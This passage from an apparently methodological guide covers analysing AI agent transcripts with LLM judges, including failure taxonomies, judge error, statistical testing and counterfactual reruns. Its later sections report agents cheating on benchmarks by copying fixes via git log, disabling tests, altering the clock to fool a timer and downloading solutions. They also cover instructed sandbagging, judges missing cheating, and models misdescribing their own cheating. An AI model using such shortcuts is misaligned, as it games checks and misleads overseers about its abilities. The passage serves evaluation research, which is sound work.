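4. GPT-5.5 reads that row in one request and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

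The code ends there and leaves the evaluator with only a model's description of other descriptions. The evaluator can then have each transcript read again and assigned to one of the categories, with citations and with the category names as the only permitted answers. This gives a count for each category that can be traced to individual runs. Someone then needs to read several transcripts from each category to check that they show the same problem, and may need to merge or split categories as a result.

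*Gym-Anything* (2026) used a similar procedure on 2,981 runs (701 passed, 2,280 failed) by agents that operate ordinary software. A model read the summaries in random batches that mixed programs, and the process produced 15 patterns. In another request, a model then compared each run's summary with all 15. Matching summaries takes much less computation than rereading transcripts, but it can't find behaviour that the summaries left out.

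A run can also contain several mistakes, so the summariser has to choose which to mention. In the ticket run, the agent first clicks the wrong date and later falsely reports the right one. One summary might describe the click and another the false report, which would put two similar runs in different categories. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, handles this by asking the model to describe the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong, though an early mistake isn't always the one that made the run fail. People then help group these descriptions into categories and write down what each one includes and excludes, which makes the categories easier to apply consistently. A model then assigns each description to a category.

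The right number of categories depends on what the evaluator wants to do with them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures from 347 test environments and produced 536 descriptions. One describes agents that keep researching until the run ends and never create the JSON file they were supposed to deliver. That problem is much easier to fix than a general "verification failure". But each description covers only about two failures on average, which is little evidence of how common each problem is. Transluce suggests starting with a few broad categories and clustering the largest ones again, until the failures are both common and specific enough for a developer to fix.

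### Why Transluce replaced hand-written rubrics

Transluce no longer recommends writing behaviour rubrics by hand. Users now describe their question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, which writes the queries and readings as a short Python script, the Analysis Plan.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents can speed up the analysis but may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story. A reader can't see these mistakes in the final answer, and finding them in the coding agent's log is tedious. An analysis plan instead shows each query with its results and each reading with its full prompt. A person can inspect and approve the prompts before Docent calls the judge. In a demonstration, Transluce used a plan to select 200 successful runs from a coding benchmark and have GPT-5.5 check them for signs of cheating.

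The analysis still needs a rubric, which the coding agent now writes as part of a reading's prompt. People have to validate the resulting labels. Transluce's notice about the change cites no test of whether these rubrics are more accurate than hand-written ones. The better reason to use plans is that readers can check how the coding agent got its answer.

Plans also make it easier to keep rubric versions apart. A reading with a changed prompt counts as a new reading, so its results don't mix with the old ones. Docent stores these results in `reading_results`, not `judge_results`, so the query at the start of this section won't find them. If someone reruns an unchanged plan, Docent returns the saved answers, so a rerun doesn't test whether the judge gives the same verdict twice.

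By default, a reading shows the judge the messages in a run but not the metadata. Hiding the metadata is useful when they include the score, because a judge that knows a run failed may look harder for a mistake. We then couldn't use its labels to tell whether that mistake is more common in failed runs. For other questions the judge needs more context, such as the intended solution when it is looking for cheating.

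Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even when there isn't one. To find out whether one agent explores files for longer before editing them, an evaluator should have the model assess each run separately and then compare the results. A direct comparison by the model can still suggest what to measure.

### Behaviour that the judge considers normal

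A model's summary of mistakes contains only what the model recognises as a mistake. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from the SWE-bench coding benchmark, where some agents used `git log`, a command that lists past changes to a project, to find the official fix and copy it. Claude Opus 4.6 called one such action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after it was given a report that described the exploit.

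Zhong and colleagues argue that Docent and Inspect Scout, the tool used in the refusal example, both require the user to have a behaviour in mind. Analysis Plans, which came out two months later, can start with an open question about why an agent fails. But they still depend on the model to mention the relevant behaviour, and it may leave out a `git log` command that it classifies as routine.

Hodoscope looks for differences between groups of runs, such as those by different agents on the same benchmark. A model describes each action without project-specific details. Software places the descriptions on a map, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others. A person reads a few actions from these areas and decides whether they are a problem.

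The table shows how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, before finding a confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without the descriptions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, Hodoscope was no better than random reading when it used the raw actions. Raw actions tend to cluster by software project, which hides similarities between actions in different projects. With general descriptions of the actions, two searches through different codebases can be grouped together.

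These figures probably understate the work a real investigation would take. The test included only actions from the group known to misbehave, while a reviewer who doesn't know which group that is has to check several groups. Comparing agents also reveals little if they all use the same shortcut to the same extent. In that case, Zhong and colleagues can compare one agent's behaviour across benchmarks, which works if the shortcut is available in only one of them.

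### MAST and other taxonomies built by people

Researchers can also develop categories by reading transcripts themselves. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known example, MAST, which covers systems in which several agents work together. *Failure as a Process* notes that the team used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without a fixed list of categories. They describe what they see in each case, group similar descriptions and revise the groups as they read more.

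MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups, which cover system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The types include ignoring another agent's input and checking a result incorrectly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven frameworks.

Once people have defined the categories, a judge can apply them to new runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against expert labels for MAST's own LLM annotator. The paper also used another judge to label failed runs, and 40 of these were checked by hand. The judge's main failure type matched the hand label in 35 of the 40, or 87.5% (95% interval 74% to 95%).

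The team uses the 94% as a reference point, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A kappa of 0.77 with 94% agreement implies that the graders would agree 74% of the time by chance. That would be normal if they answered yes or no for each type and about 15% of the answers were yes, but very high for a choice among 14 types unless one type dominated. Choosing the main failure is harder than answering yes or no for each type, so 87.5% isn't necessarily a worse result.

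Judges may need more help with detailed categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found models too unreliable to label whole debate transcripts directly. The models sometimes recognised broad categories, but struggled to identify which turn caused a failure or whether a later reply had repaired it. The study's own annotation process first extracts the relevant evidence, then maps it to the taxonomy.

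A taxonomy like MAST is useful mainly because different studies can use the same definitions. Clusters from a language model can change when the model, the prompt or the sample changes, so their sizes are hard to compare between studies. But an existing taxonomy may fit a new agent badly. For example, MAST's category for ignoring another agent's input can't apply to an agent that works alone, and such an agent may also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category where the judge can explain cases that don't fit. If many runs are put in that category, the evaluator can cluster the explanations and extend the taxonomy.

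Neither method by itself explains why runs fail. *Failure as a Process* criticises MAST for describing failures without an explanatory structure. *Ask Your Advisor* treats the labels only as a description of the failures that remain. It labelled no successful runs, so its data can't show whether the same problems are less common when agents succeed.

### What readers can verify in Docent and Inspect Scout

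Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents an open-source tool that runs judges and text searches over transcripts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the institute developed the tool with Meridian Labs. Docent and Scout both connect verdicts to transcripts, but they make different parts of the analysis easy to check.

| What to check | Docent | Inspect Scout |
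|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a verdict | Clickable citations, if the output format includes them | Explanation with references to numbered messages |
| Which runs the judge read | Query and results in the plan | Filter in the code or configuration |
| Instructions to the judge | Full prompt in the plan | Code of the scanner |
| Agreement with people | Human labels that users upload | Human labels that Scout compares with the results |
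| Failed judge calls | Marked in the result type | Recorded as errors, which users can retry |
| Clustering and later steps | Part of the same plan | Usually the user's own code, working on exported results |

Docent makes it easier than Scout does to trace a conclusion back through several steps, for instance from a cluster to its summaries and then to the transcripts. Scout has a more direct way to check a judge against human labels. It also saves the results with the scan's configuration and errors, so anyone with the files can analyse them independently.

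Either tool can still give the judge too little information. Scout's standard function for preparing a transcript leaves out system messages, which usually contain the developer's standing instructions to the agent. Unless the evaluator changes this setting, a judge can't tell whether the agent broke a rule that appears only in those messages.

Small errors in a scanner's code can also change verdicts. The Meridian Labs documentation includes a custom scanner that uses a judge to check whether a faulty environment kept the agent from finishing its task. The code records "yes" only if that is the first word of the judge's reply, and "no" otherwise. The table therefore shows a working environment if the judge replies "I cannot assess this" or puts asterisks around "Yes" to make it bold. Scout's built-in LLM scanner avoids this by checking the answer's format and prompting the judge again if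 necessary.

In both tools, citations help mainly with verdicts that report a refusal or a false claim. A "no" verdict has no passage to cite, so checking it means reading the transcript for a refusal or false claim the judge may have missed.

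## How do you test whether a pattern in the verdicts is real?

Suppose a judge flags loops in 28% of an agent's failed runs and 17% of its passed runs. Loops may make the agent fail, but the judge may also raise more false alarms in failed runs, or hard tasks may produce both loops and failures. The difference may also be due to chance, especially if loops were the only one of 40 behaviours that showed one. Even if the pattern is real, preventing loops might not make any of the failed runs pass.

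### How judge errors distort a pattern

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity for a behaviour are the same in both groups, its errors shrink a true difference but can't create one. As with success rates, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by J. If loops occur in 30% of failed runs and 10% of passed runs, and J is 0.6, the judged gap is 12 points instead of 20.

Errors in the outcome verdict shrink the gap further, because they put some runs in the wrong group. In the 200-run example used earlier for PPI++, people passed 67% of the runs that the judge passed and 9% of those it failed. Grouping runs by that judge's verdicts multiplies the gap by 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58, provided its outcome errors are unrelated to loops. The 12-point gap then shrinks to 7 points, and the evaluator needs roughly eight times as many runs to detect the pattern as with perfect labels.

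If the judge's error rates differ between the groups, its verdicts can show a pattern that doesn't exist in the runs. Suppose 10% of runs contain a loop, whether they passed or failed and whatever their length, and the judge catches 90% of these loops. Among runs without a loop, it wrongly reports one in 5% of short runs and 25% of long runs.

| | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that are short | 80% | 20% |
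| Real loops that the judge flags | 9% | 9% |
| False-alarm rate on runs without a loop | 9% | 21% |
| False alarms as a share of all runs | 8% | 19% |
| Runs flagged | 17% | 28% |

With 500 runs in each group, a standard significance test would give a p-value below 0.0001. Judging more runs would only make the false pattern look more certain.

Comparing runs of similar length reveals the error here. The judge flags 13.5% of short runs and 31.5% of long runs, and these rates are the same for runs that passed and runs that failed. But the evaluator has to suspect that length matters before trying this comparison, and it can hide a real effect. If loops make an agent fail by using up its steps, they also make its runs longer, so comparing only runs of equal length removes part of the difference that loops cause.

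Human labels from each group avoid this problem. If people checked the flagged runs, they would confirm 53% of the flags in passed runs and 32% in failed runs. Multiplying these percentages by the flag rates gives confirmed loops in 9% of runs in both groups, so the pattern disappears. People also need to check some unflagged runs, because the judge might miss more loops in one group than in the other.

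A few human labels won't be enough. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 before it applies a PPI correction. That is a sensible minimum, but in this example 15 random runs would contain only one or two loops.

### When one judge supplies both labels

A judge that misreads a run can get both the outcome and the behaviour wrong. If it overlooks the date in the ticket run, it will pass the run and report no false claim of success, whereas noticing the date would change both labels. The two labels are therefore related partly because they depend on the same reading.

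This can also produce a pattern where none exists. Suppose half of all runs succeed, 10% contain a loop, and the two are unrelated. The judge can't follow a random fifth of the transcripts and labels each of those runs both "failed" and "loop". It labels the rest correctly. Loops then appear in 40% of the runs it fails and 10% of the runs it passes. If the outcomes came from a programmatic check instead, the judge would flag loops in 28% of passing and failing runs alike.

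Outcomes are therefore best taken from a program or from people. If judges have to produce both labels, using separate requests and different models helps only partly, because different models share many errors.

As the previous section explained, an evaluator who wants to compare passed and failed runs also shouldn't show the behaviour judge the score. Dubois and colleagues include the score in the context an evaluator can give the judge, which makes sense for explaining one known failure. Removing the score from the metadata may not hide the result, since the transcript can contain a failed test or an apology. For behaviour that happens early in a run, the evaluator can cut the transcript before the result becomes visible.

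*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) took a similar precaution by giving each failure one label and fixing all the labels before loading the results of the runs they would be compared with. Only 305 of the 2,225 labels came from a judge, Qwen3.5-9B. The others came from logged errors, evaluator records and fixed answer rules.

Another 1,714 failures got no label. A category that covers 30% of the labelled failures could account for between 17% and 60% of all failures, depending on what the unlabelled ones are. The paper requires an audit of a stratified sample of the unlabelled cases, followed by either a weighted estimate or a worst-case range, before anyone applies its percentages to all failures.

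### Patterns that come from the choice of tasks

The tasks in a benchmark can create a pattern even if every label is right. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent runs in which an attacker plants a malicious instruction. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, the instruction reached the agent in a response from a service the agent had called.

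By design, 84.6% of the labelled tasks deliver the instruction through a service response, so the pattern alone doesn't show a serious weakness in how agents handle such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which includes 1 (no difference).

The labelling rules also found the agent's first contact with the instruction more often for service responses (97% of cases) than for the other routes (69%). Pakhomov and Nijkamp concluded that the data couldn't answer their question.

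Pooling different kinds of task can also hide opposite patterns. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested whether transcript length predicts failure in customer-service runs. The overall AUROC was 0.64, which suggests that failed runs are longer. It was 0.74 for airline tasks but 0.46 for retail tasks, so failed retail runs were, if anything, slightly shorter.

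### Testing the hypothesis on new runs

Dubois and colleagues stress that exploring transcripts doesn't provide evidence by itself. The runs that suggested a pattern will usually seem to confirm it, because the evaluator noticed the pattern in them. A fair test needs runs that weren't used to form the hypothesis or revise the rubric.

The simplest way to test a pattern on runs that weren't used to find it is to set aside half of the tasks at the start. Splitting by run is weaker if agents attempted each task several times, since attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Before opening the second half, the evaluator should write down the hypothesis, the rubric, the groups to compare and the statistical test.

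According to Transluce, having a model compare two agents directly can generate hypotheses but not confirm them. Its recipe for finding out why one agent underperforms shows why. The recipe selects tasks where that agent did worse, then has a model compare one of that agent's failed runs with the other agent's successful ones. If two equally good agents each succeeded half the time and attempted each task once, this contrast would appear by chance on a quarter of tasks. Any difference the model finds may also come from comparing a failure with a success, rather than from which agent produced the run.

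To test a proposed difference between agents, the judge should label every run on the tasks set aside for the test, one run at a time and without knowing which agent produced it. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 200 tasks once each, and the judge flags a behaviour in 30 of A's runs and 18 of B's.

| | B flagged | B not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 10 | 20 |
| A not flagged | 8 | 162 |

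The difference is 6 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and from 0.9 to 11.1 if the evaluator uses the fact that some tasks provoke the behaviour in both agents. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends such paired comparisons, with an interval for the difference itself. Pairing removes noise from the tasks, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to flag one agent too often.

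The same idea works for passes and failures. If an agent attempted each task ten times, the evaluator can compare its passed and failed attempts at the same task, so task difficulty can't explain the pattern.

### Modelling tasks and agents together

With many agents and repeated attempts, a hierarchical model can use all the runs at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. For a behaviour label, a simple version would be

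log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βF + a + t,

where p is the probability that the judge flags a run and F is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it passed. The terms a and t are the effects of the agent and the task. β measures whether failed runs get more flags than passed runs by the same agent on the same task.

The model is hierarchical because it treats the task effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. This partial pooling pulls estimates towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few runs. Suppose the average flag rate is 10%, and the variation between tasks gives this average the weight of ten runs. If a task has two runs and the judge flags both, its estimated rate is (1 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 25%, not 100%. If a task has 20 runs and the judge flags them all, the estimate is 70%.

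*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore hierarchical structure can produce false differences between models. On an agent benchmark, its hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. But partial pooling is designed to make estimates stable, so their stability doesn't show that they are right. NIST, the US standards agency, found that well-specified hierarchical models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and more efficient estimates of uncertainty. It notes that the hierarchical models need more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

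To test whether two models perform equally well, the evaluator should calculate the interval for the difference between them and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter. *HiBayES* instead concludes that they perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Intervals of 30% to 70% and 20% to 80% meet that condition, but they only show that there is too little data.

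The formula above also treats the judge's labels as correct, so in the loop example it would show a clear link between loops and failure. Adding run length would remove that link but could also hide a real one, as described earlier. It is better to include human labels and let the grader effect differ between passed and failed runs, as the Skewed Score model does for agents.

### Allowing for the number of patterns searched

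If an evaluator tests 20 behaviours unrelated to failure, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming independent tests. Testing 15 such behaviours in each of four agents would produce three false findings on average.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large and reporting only the results before it. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported at or below 5%. The evaluator compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/m and reports every result up to the last one that passes, even if some earlier ones fail.

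| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two of these patterns pass Holm's method, and three pass Benjamini–Hochberg, which is less strict. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing what to investigate further, while Holm suits claims an evaluator will publish as established. Naagarajan and Streif, for example, named three tests in advance, applied Holm's method to them and described all their other analyses as exploratory.

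Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models need no such adjustment because they estimate all effects together. Partial pooling does reduce false findings among the tasks or agents in the model, but it can't account for five earlier versions of the rubric or behaviours that someone tested and then dropped.

The number of hypotheses tested is also unclear when a language model reads hundreds of transcripts and proposes one pattern, because nobody knows how many others it could have proposed. Testing on new runs solves this. If the evaluator tests three hypotheses on the second half of the tasks, only those three tests need to be counted.

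### Would removing the behaviour rescue the run?

A pattern that passes all these tests is still only an association. If a website is down, an agent may reload the page until it runs out of steps. The judge correctly labels the loop, but the loop did not cause the failure, since an agent that stopped after two attempts would fail too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the MAST study found that agents failed to verify results in many successful runs too. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), most methods for finding the cause of a failure rely on observed runs and never test whether changing the suspected cause would change the outcome.

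The most direct test is an experiment on the whole agent. To find out whether loops lower the success rate, an evaluator can add a rule that blocks repeated actions and run the same tasks with and without it. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, uses this approach for coding agents that fix several bugs in one repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the repository was reset to a correct state and 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

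An experiment that changes the agent's behaviour, such as blocking loops, can also change the judge's accuracy. Blocking loops makes runs shorter, and if the judge misses fewer successes in short runs, its pass rate would rise even if the agent succeeded no more often. The outcomes should therefore come from a programmatic check or from people.

### Rerunning from the blamed step

Testing why a single run failed takes more work. The evaluator restores the agent and its environment to the moment before the blamed step, changes only that step, and lets the agent continue several times. The evaluator should also let the agent continue several times from the same point without the change, because agents often succeed on a second attempt.

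*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested blamed steps this way. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, powered the agents. It also named a faulty step in each attempt and wrote an edited instruction or plan. The system then continued from that step three times with the edit in place. An explanation counted as validated if at least two continuations succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit at least twice but made little progress, as judged by GPT-5.

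| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Many cases were inconclusive because the agent lacked an ability it needed. For instance, one agent couldn't follow the instruction to go to the bottom of a page because it had no tool for that. After the team improved the tools, three such cases could be solved.

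The validated share may be too high because the comparison doesn't include runs that continued without an edit. If unedited runs succeed 30% of the time, at least two of three will succeed in 22% of cases. An edit can also help by giving the agent a better plan, without correcting the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another method, REFLECT, which addresses this by also testing placebo messages and edits at the wrong step.

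*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) had a model propose three small corrections for each candidate step and blamed the step if any of them turned failure into success. It counted 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) as repaired. However, the team reran only the Python programming tasks. For the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the repairs, the method predicted whether the corrected run would succeed.

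Even a real repair doesn't show that the corrected step was the cause. On the programming tasks, *CausalFlow* repaired 41% of failures, while a method that has the model revise its whole answer repaired 80%.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns steps without editing them. The method keeps all steps before a chosen one, lets the agent decide that step again, and records how often the new runs fail. In the ticket run, repeating an early step such as the search would often lead to success, but only because the agent gets another chance to pick the date. Shah therefore blames the last step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

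The step blamed for a failure can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent would notice the wrong date in 5% of reruns before paying, an analyst using 20 reruns would probably miss this and blame the date. With 500 reruns, the analyst would blame the payment instead. When a failure requires two mistakes, Shah divides the responsibility between them using Shapley values, which average each step's effect over all combinations of the others. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models.

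All these methods assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of the agent, on 24 saved states from a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restarted from a saved state with the original run's random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) always agreed with each other, but differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of the 24 cases, depending on how often tools failed. The saved states did not include the generator's position in its random sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grades were the same throughout, so comparing only the grades would have missed the problem.

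### Do judges and people blame the same step?

Most studies of failure attribution compare a model's answer with a person's, without rerunning anything. The best-known test set is Who&When (2025), in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

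The prompts caused part of this poor result. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step-level accuracy on the hand-built part of the set from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance in the prompt.

The human labels are also uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and doubted the marked step in 14. Some runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistake, and in seven cases the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 named the marked step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. The team noticed the problem while comparing model answers with the labels, so it may have been more likely to doubt labels that the models had contradicted.

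Two answers can also name different steps and both be correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the step where an error enters a run, while Who&When marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the ticket run, the error enters when the agent clicks Friday, but a reader could mark the payment step, because correcting the date there would still have prevented the failure. The paper therefore counts a real disagreement only when the origin it finds comes after the step that people marked.

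Many failures may have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. In the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label marked the point where it gave up, usually the end of the run. Always choosing the last step therefore matched between 67% and 96% of the labels without using the content of the runs, but did little better than chance on failures with a verified step. A judge's accuracy at finding the faulty step is hard to interpret without comparing it to this rule's accuracy on the same runs.

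## What has reading transcripts changed about reported scores?

Reading transcripts has changed some reported scores a lot and others very little. Installing missing software raised one agent's success rate by 9 points, while a US government agency searched old transcripts and found that cheating explained well under 1% of the results on two well-known benchmarks. In June 2026, evaluators estimated that one model could do tasks of about 11 hours or of more than 270 hours, depending on how they scored the runs in which it cheated.

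### Scores that were too low

In March 2025, Transluce used Docent to analyse runs of GPT-4o on InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators have used to assess cyber risk. The agent had solved 68.6% of the tasks, and the transcripts showed that it had tried to use software packages missing from its environment. After Transluce added them, the solve rate rose to 78%. Part of the gain could be chance, since results vary between attempts, but rerunning the agent with only that change gives much better evidence than the transcripts alone that the missing packages had held it back.

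In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults on a larger scale in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They audited it with automated checks and an LLM judge and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They then released a repaired version, 2.1, and compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points. The ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, though a typical agent could still have moved one or two places. Faults like these matter more for measuring what an agent can do than for finding which agent is best.

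Refusals and provider filters can also hide an agent's ability. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity runs, described in the first section, one agent set off its provider's policy filter in 30% of attempts. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. Several agents in effect described the task as unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. The institute reports these figures without error rates and doesn't adjust the pass rates.

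Adjusting a score for the attempts the filter stopped could change it a lot. Suppose an agent passes 40% of its attempts, and the filter stops 30%, all of which fail. The agent then passes 40/70 = 57% of the attempts that weren't stopped. But if the filter mostly stops attempts at hard tasks, 57% overstates what the agent would achieve without the filter.

Reading transcripts sometimes explains a score without changing it. Transluce used the recipe described in the previous section to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. The recipe compares the newer model's failures with the older model's successes, and uses a language model to judge whether the successful runs succeeded because they avoided the mistake made in the failed ones. That judgment still needs to be tested on new runs. If the cause turned out to be a faulty task, evaluators would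 have to repair the task and rerun both agents before comparing them again.

### Scores that were too high

In late 2025, CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, searched transcripts from its past evaluations for passes the agents hadn't earned. It counted a run if the agent had exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it worked in practice.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs that passed this way |
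|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code that only satisfies the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashing the server without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three judge models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and the original score, and rated their confidence in any suspected shortcut from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every successful case. The judges needed the score because they were looking for unearned passes and had struggled to tell from the transcript whether a run had passed. The percentages are lower bounds because the judges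 may have missed some cases.

The percentages also pool all the models, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, all five passes from disabled checks or test-specific code came from o4-mini. It attempted 498 tasks once each, so these passes raised its score by 1.0 percentage point, which could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. In one task, the agent had to use a known flaw to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead made the server stop responding by sending it an endless stream of random data, and the grader accepted this. CAISI's version has only 15 tasks, so an agent that always exploits one such loophole gains almost 7 percentage points.

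Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. A high rate of attempted cheating therefore doesn't mean a score is too high.

CAISI's write-up gives no corrected scores, but CAISI did change its evaluations. Coding agents now work offline, and agents on cybersecurity tasks can install packages but can visit only approved websites. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. It learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had not allowed it, so their scores and CAISI's came from running the benchmark under different conditions.

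Terminal-Bench's maintainers changed scores on their leaderboard. According to their *Leaderboard integrity update*, an agent called ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers rescored those runs to zero, although the announcement doesn't give the drop in ForgeCode's total score. Under the new rules, developers must submit a transcript for every passing run. A judge agent reads them all, and any run that exploits a loophole scores zero. Developers can challenge the judge's verdicts.

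The rules treat cheating by a developer separately. OpenBlock, for example, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent OB-1, and the maintainers removed the agent from the leaderboard.

### How many of these runs can a judge find?

A judge that decides whether a pass counts needs to be validated itself. METR built *MALT* (2025) for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks, from agents using 21 models. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs, of which 1,014 were free of problems.

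The reviewed set includes 103 runs of what METR calls reward hacking, in which an agent tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. In another 32 runs, the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. METR found few natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and none of the most serious kinds, so it instructed models to sabotage tasks, refuse some of them or hold back in other ways. This produced 1,505 more runs.

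The judges read each transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10. GPT-5 was the best judge overall. METR also reports how many bad runs the best judges caught with a score cut-off that flags 5% of harmless runs. That is about as many false alarms as its staff can review during an evaluation.

| Behaviour | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% false alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
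| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

These figures are good enough for choosing runs to read, but not for rescoring runs automatically. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 runs and cheats in 20 of them. The judge would flag about 17 of the 20 and 49 of the 980 honest passes, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If the evaluator failed every flagged run, an agent that never cheated would lose 5% of its passes. Terminal-Bench's judge may have a lower false-alarm rate, but the announcement gives no error rates, so the right to challenge the judge's verdicts is important.

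The sandbagging figure is also weaker evidence than the reward-hacking one. The sandbagging runs come mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions to sandbag, and METR had another model edit Claude's reasoning to remove any mention of those instructions. METR says these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging might not be visible in a transcript at all. For example, if an agent imitated a weaker model, its transcript would look like one from that model.

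Judges also miss blatant cheating. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster instead changed the clock, so that the scorer measured a thousandth of the real time. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". During an evaluation, METR's judges also missed some obvious cases that METR later found by other methods. METR had already used unusually high scores and keyword searches to help find cheating for the dataset, so it makes sense to keep using them alongside a judge.

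Asking an agent about its behaviour is no substitute for reading the transcript. In the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), models that had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks described their action as wrong less than half the time, and their stated reasoning often didn't mention it either. The institute used an LLM judge to find the attempts and checked the judge against cases people had identified. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of runs as 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

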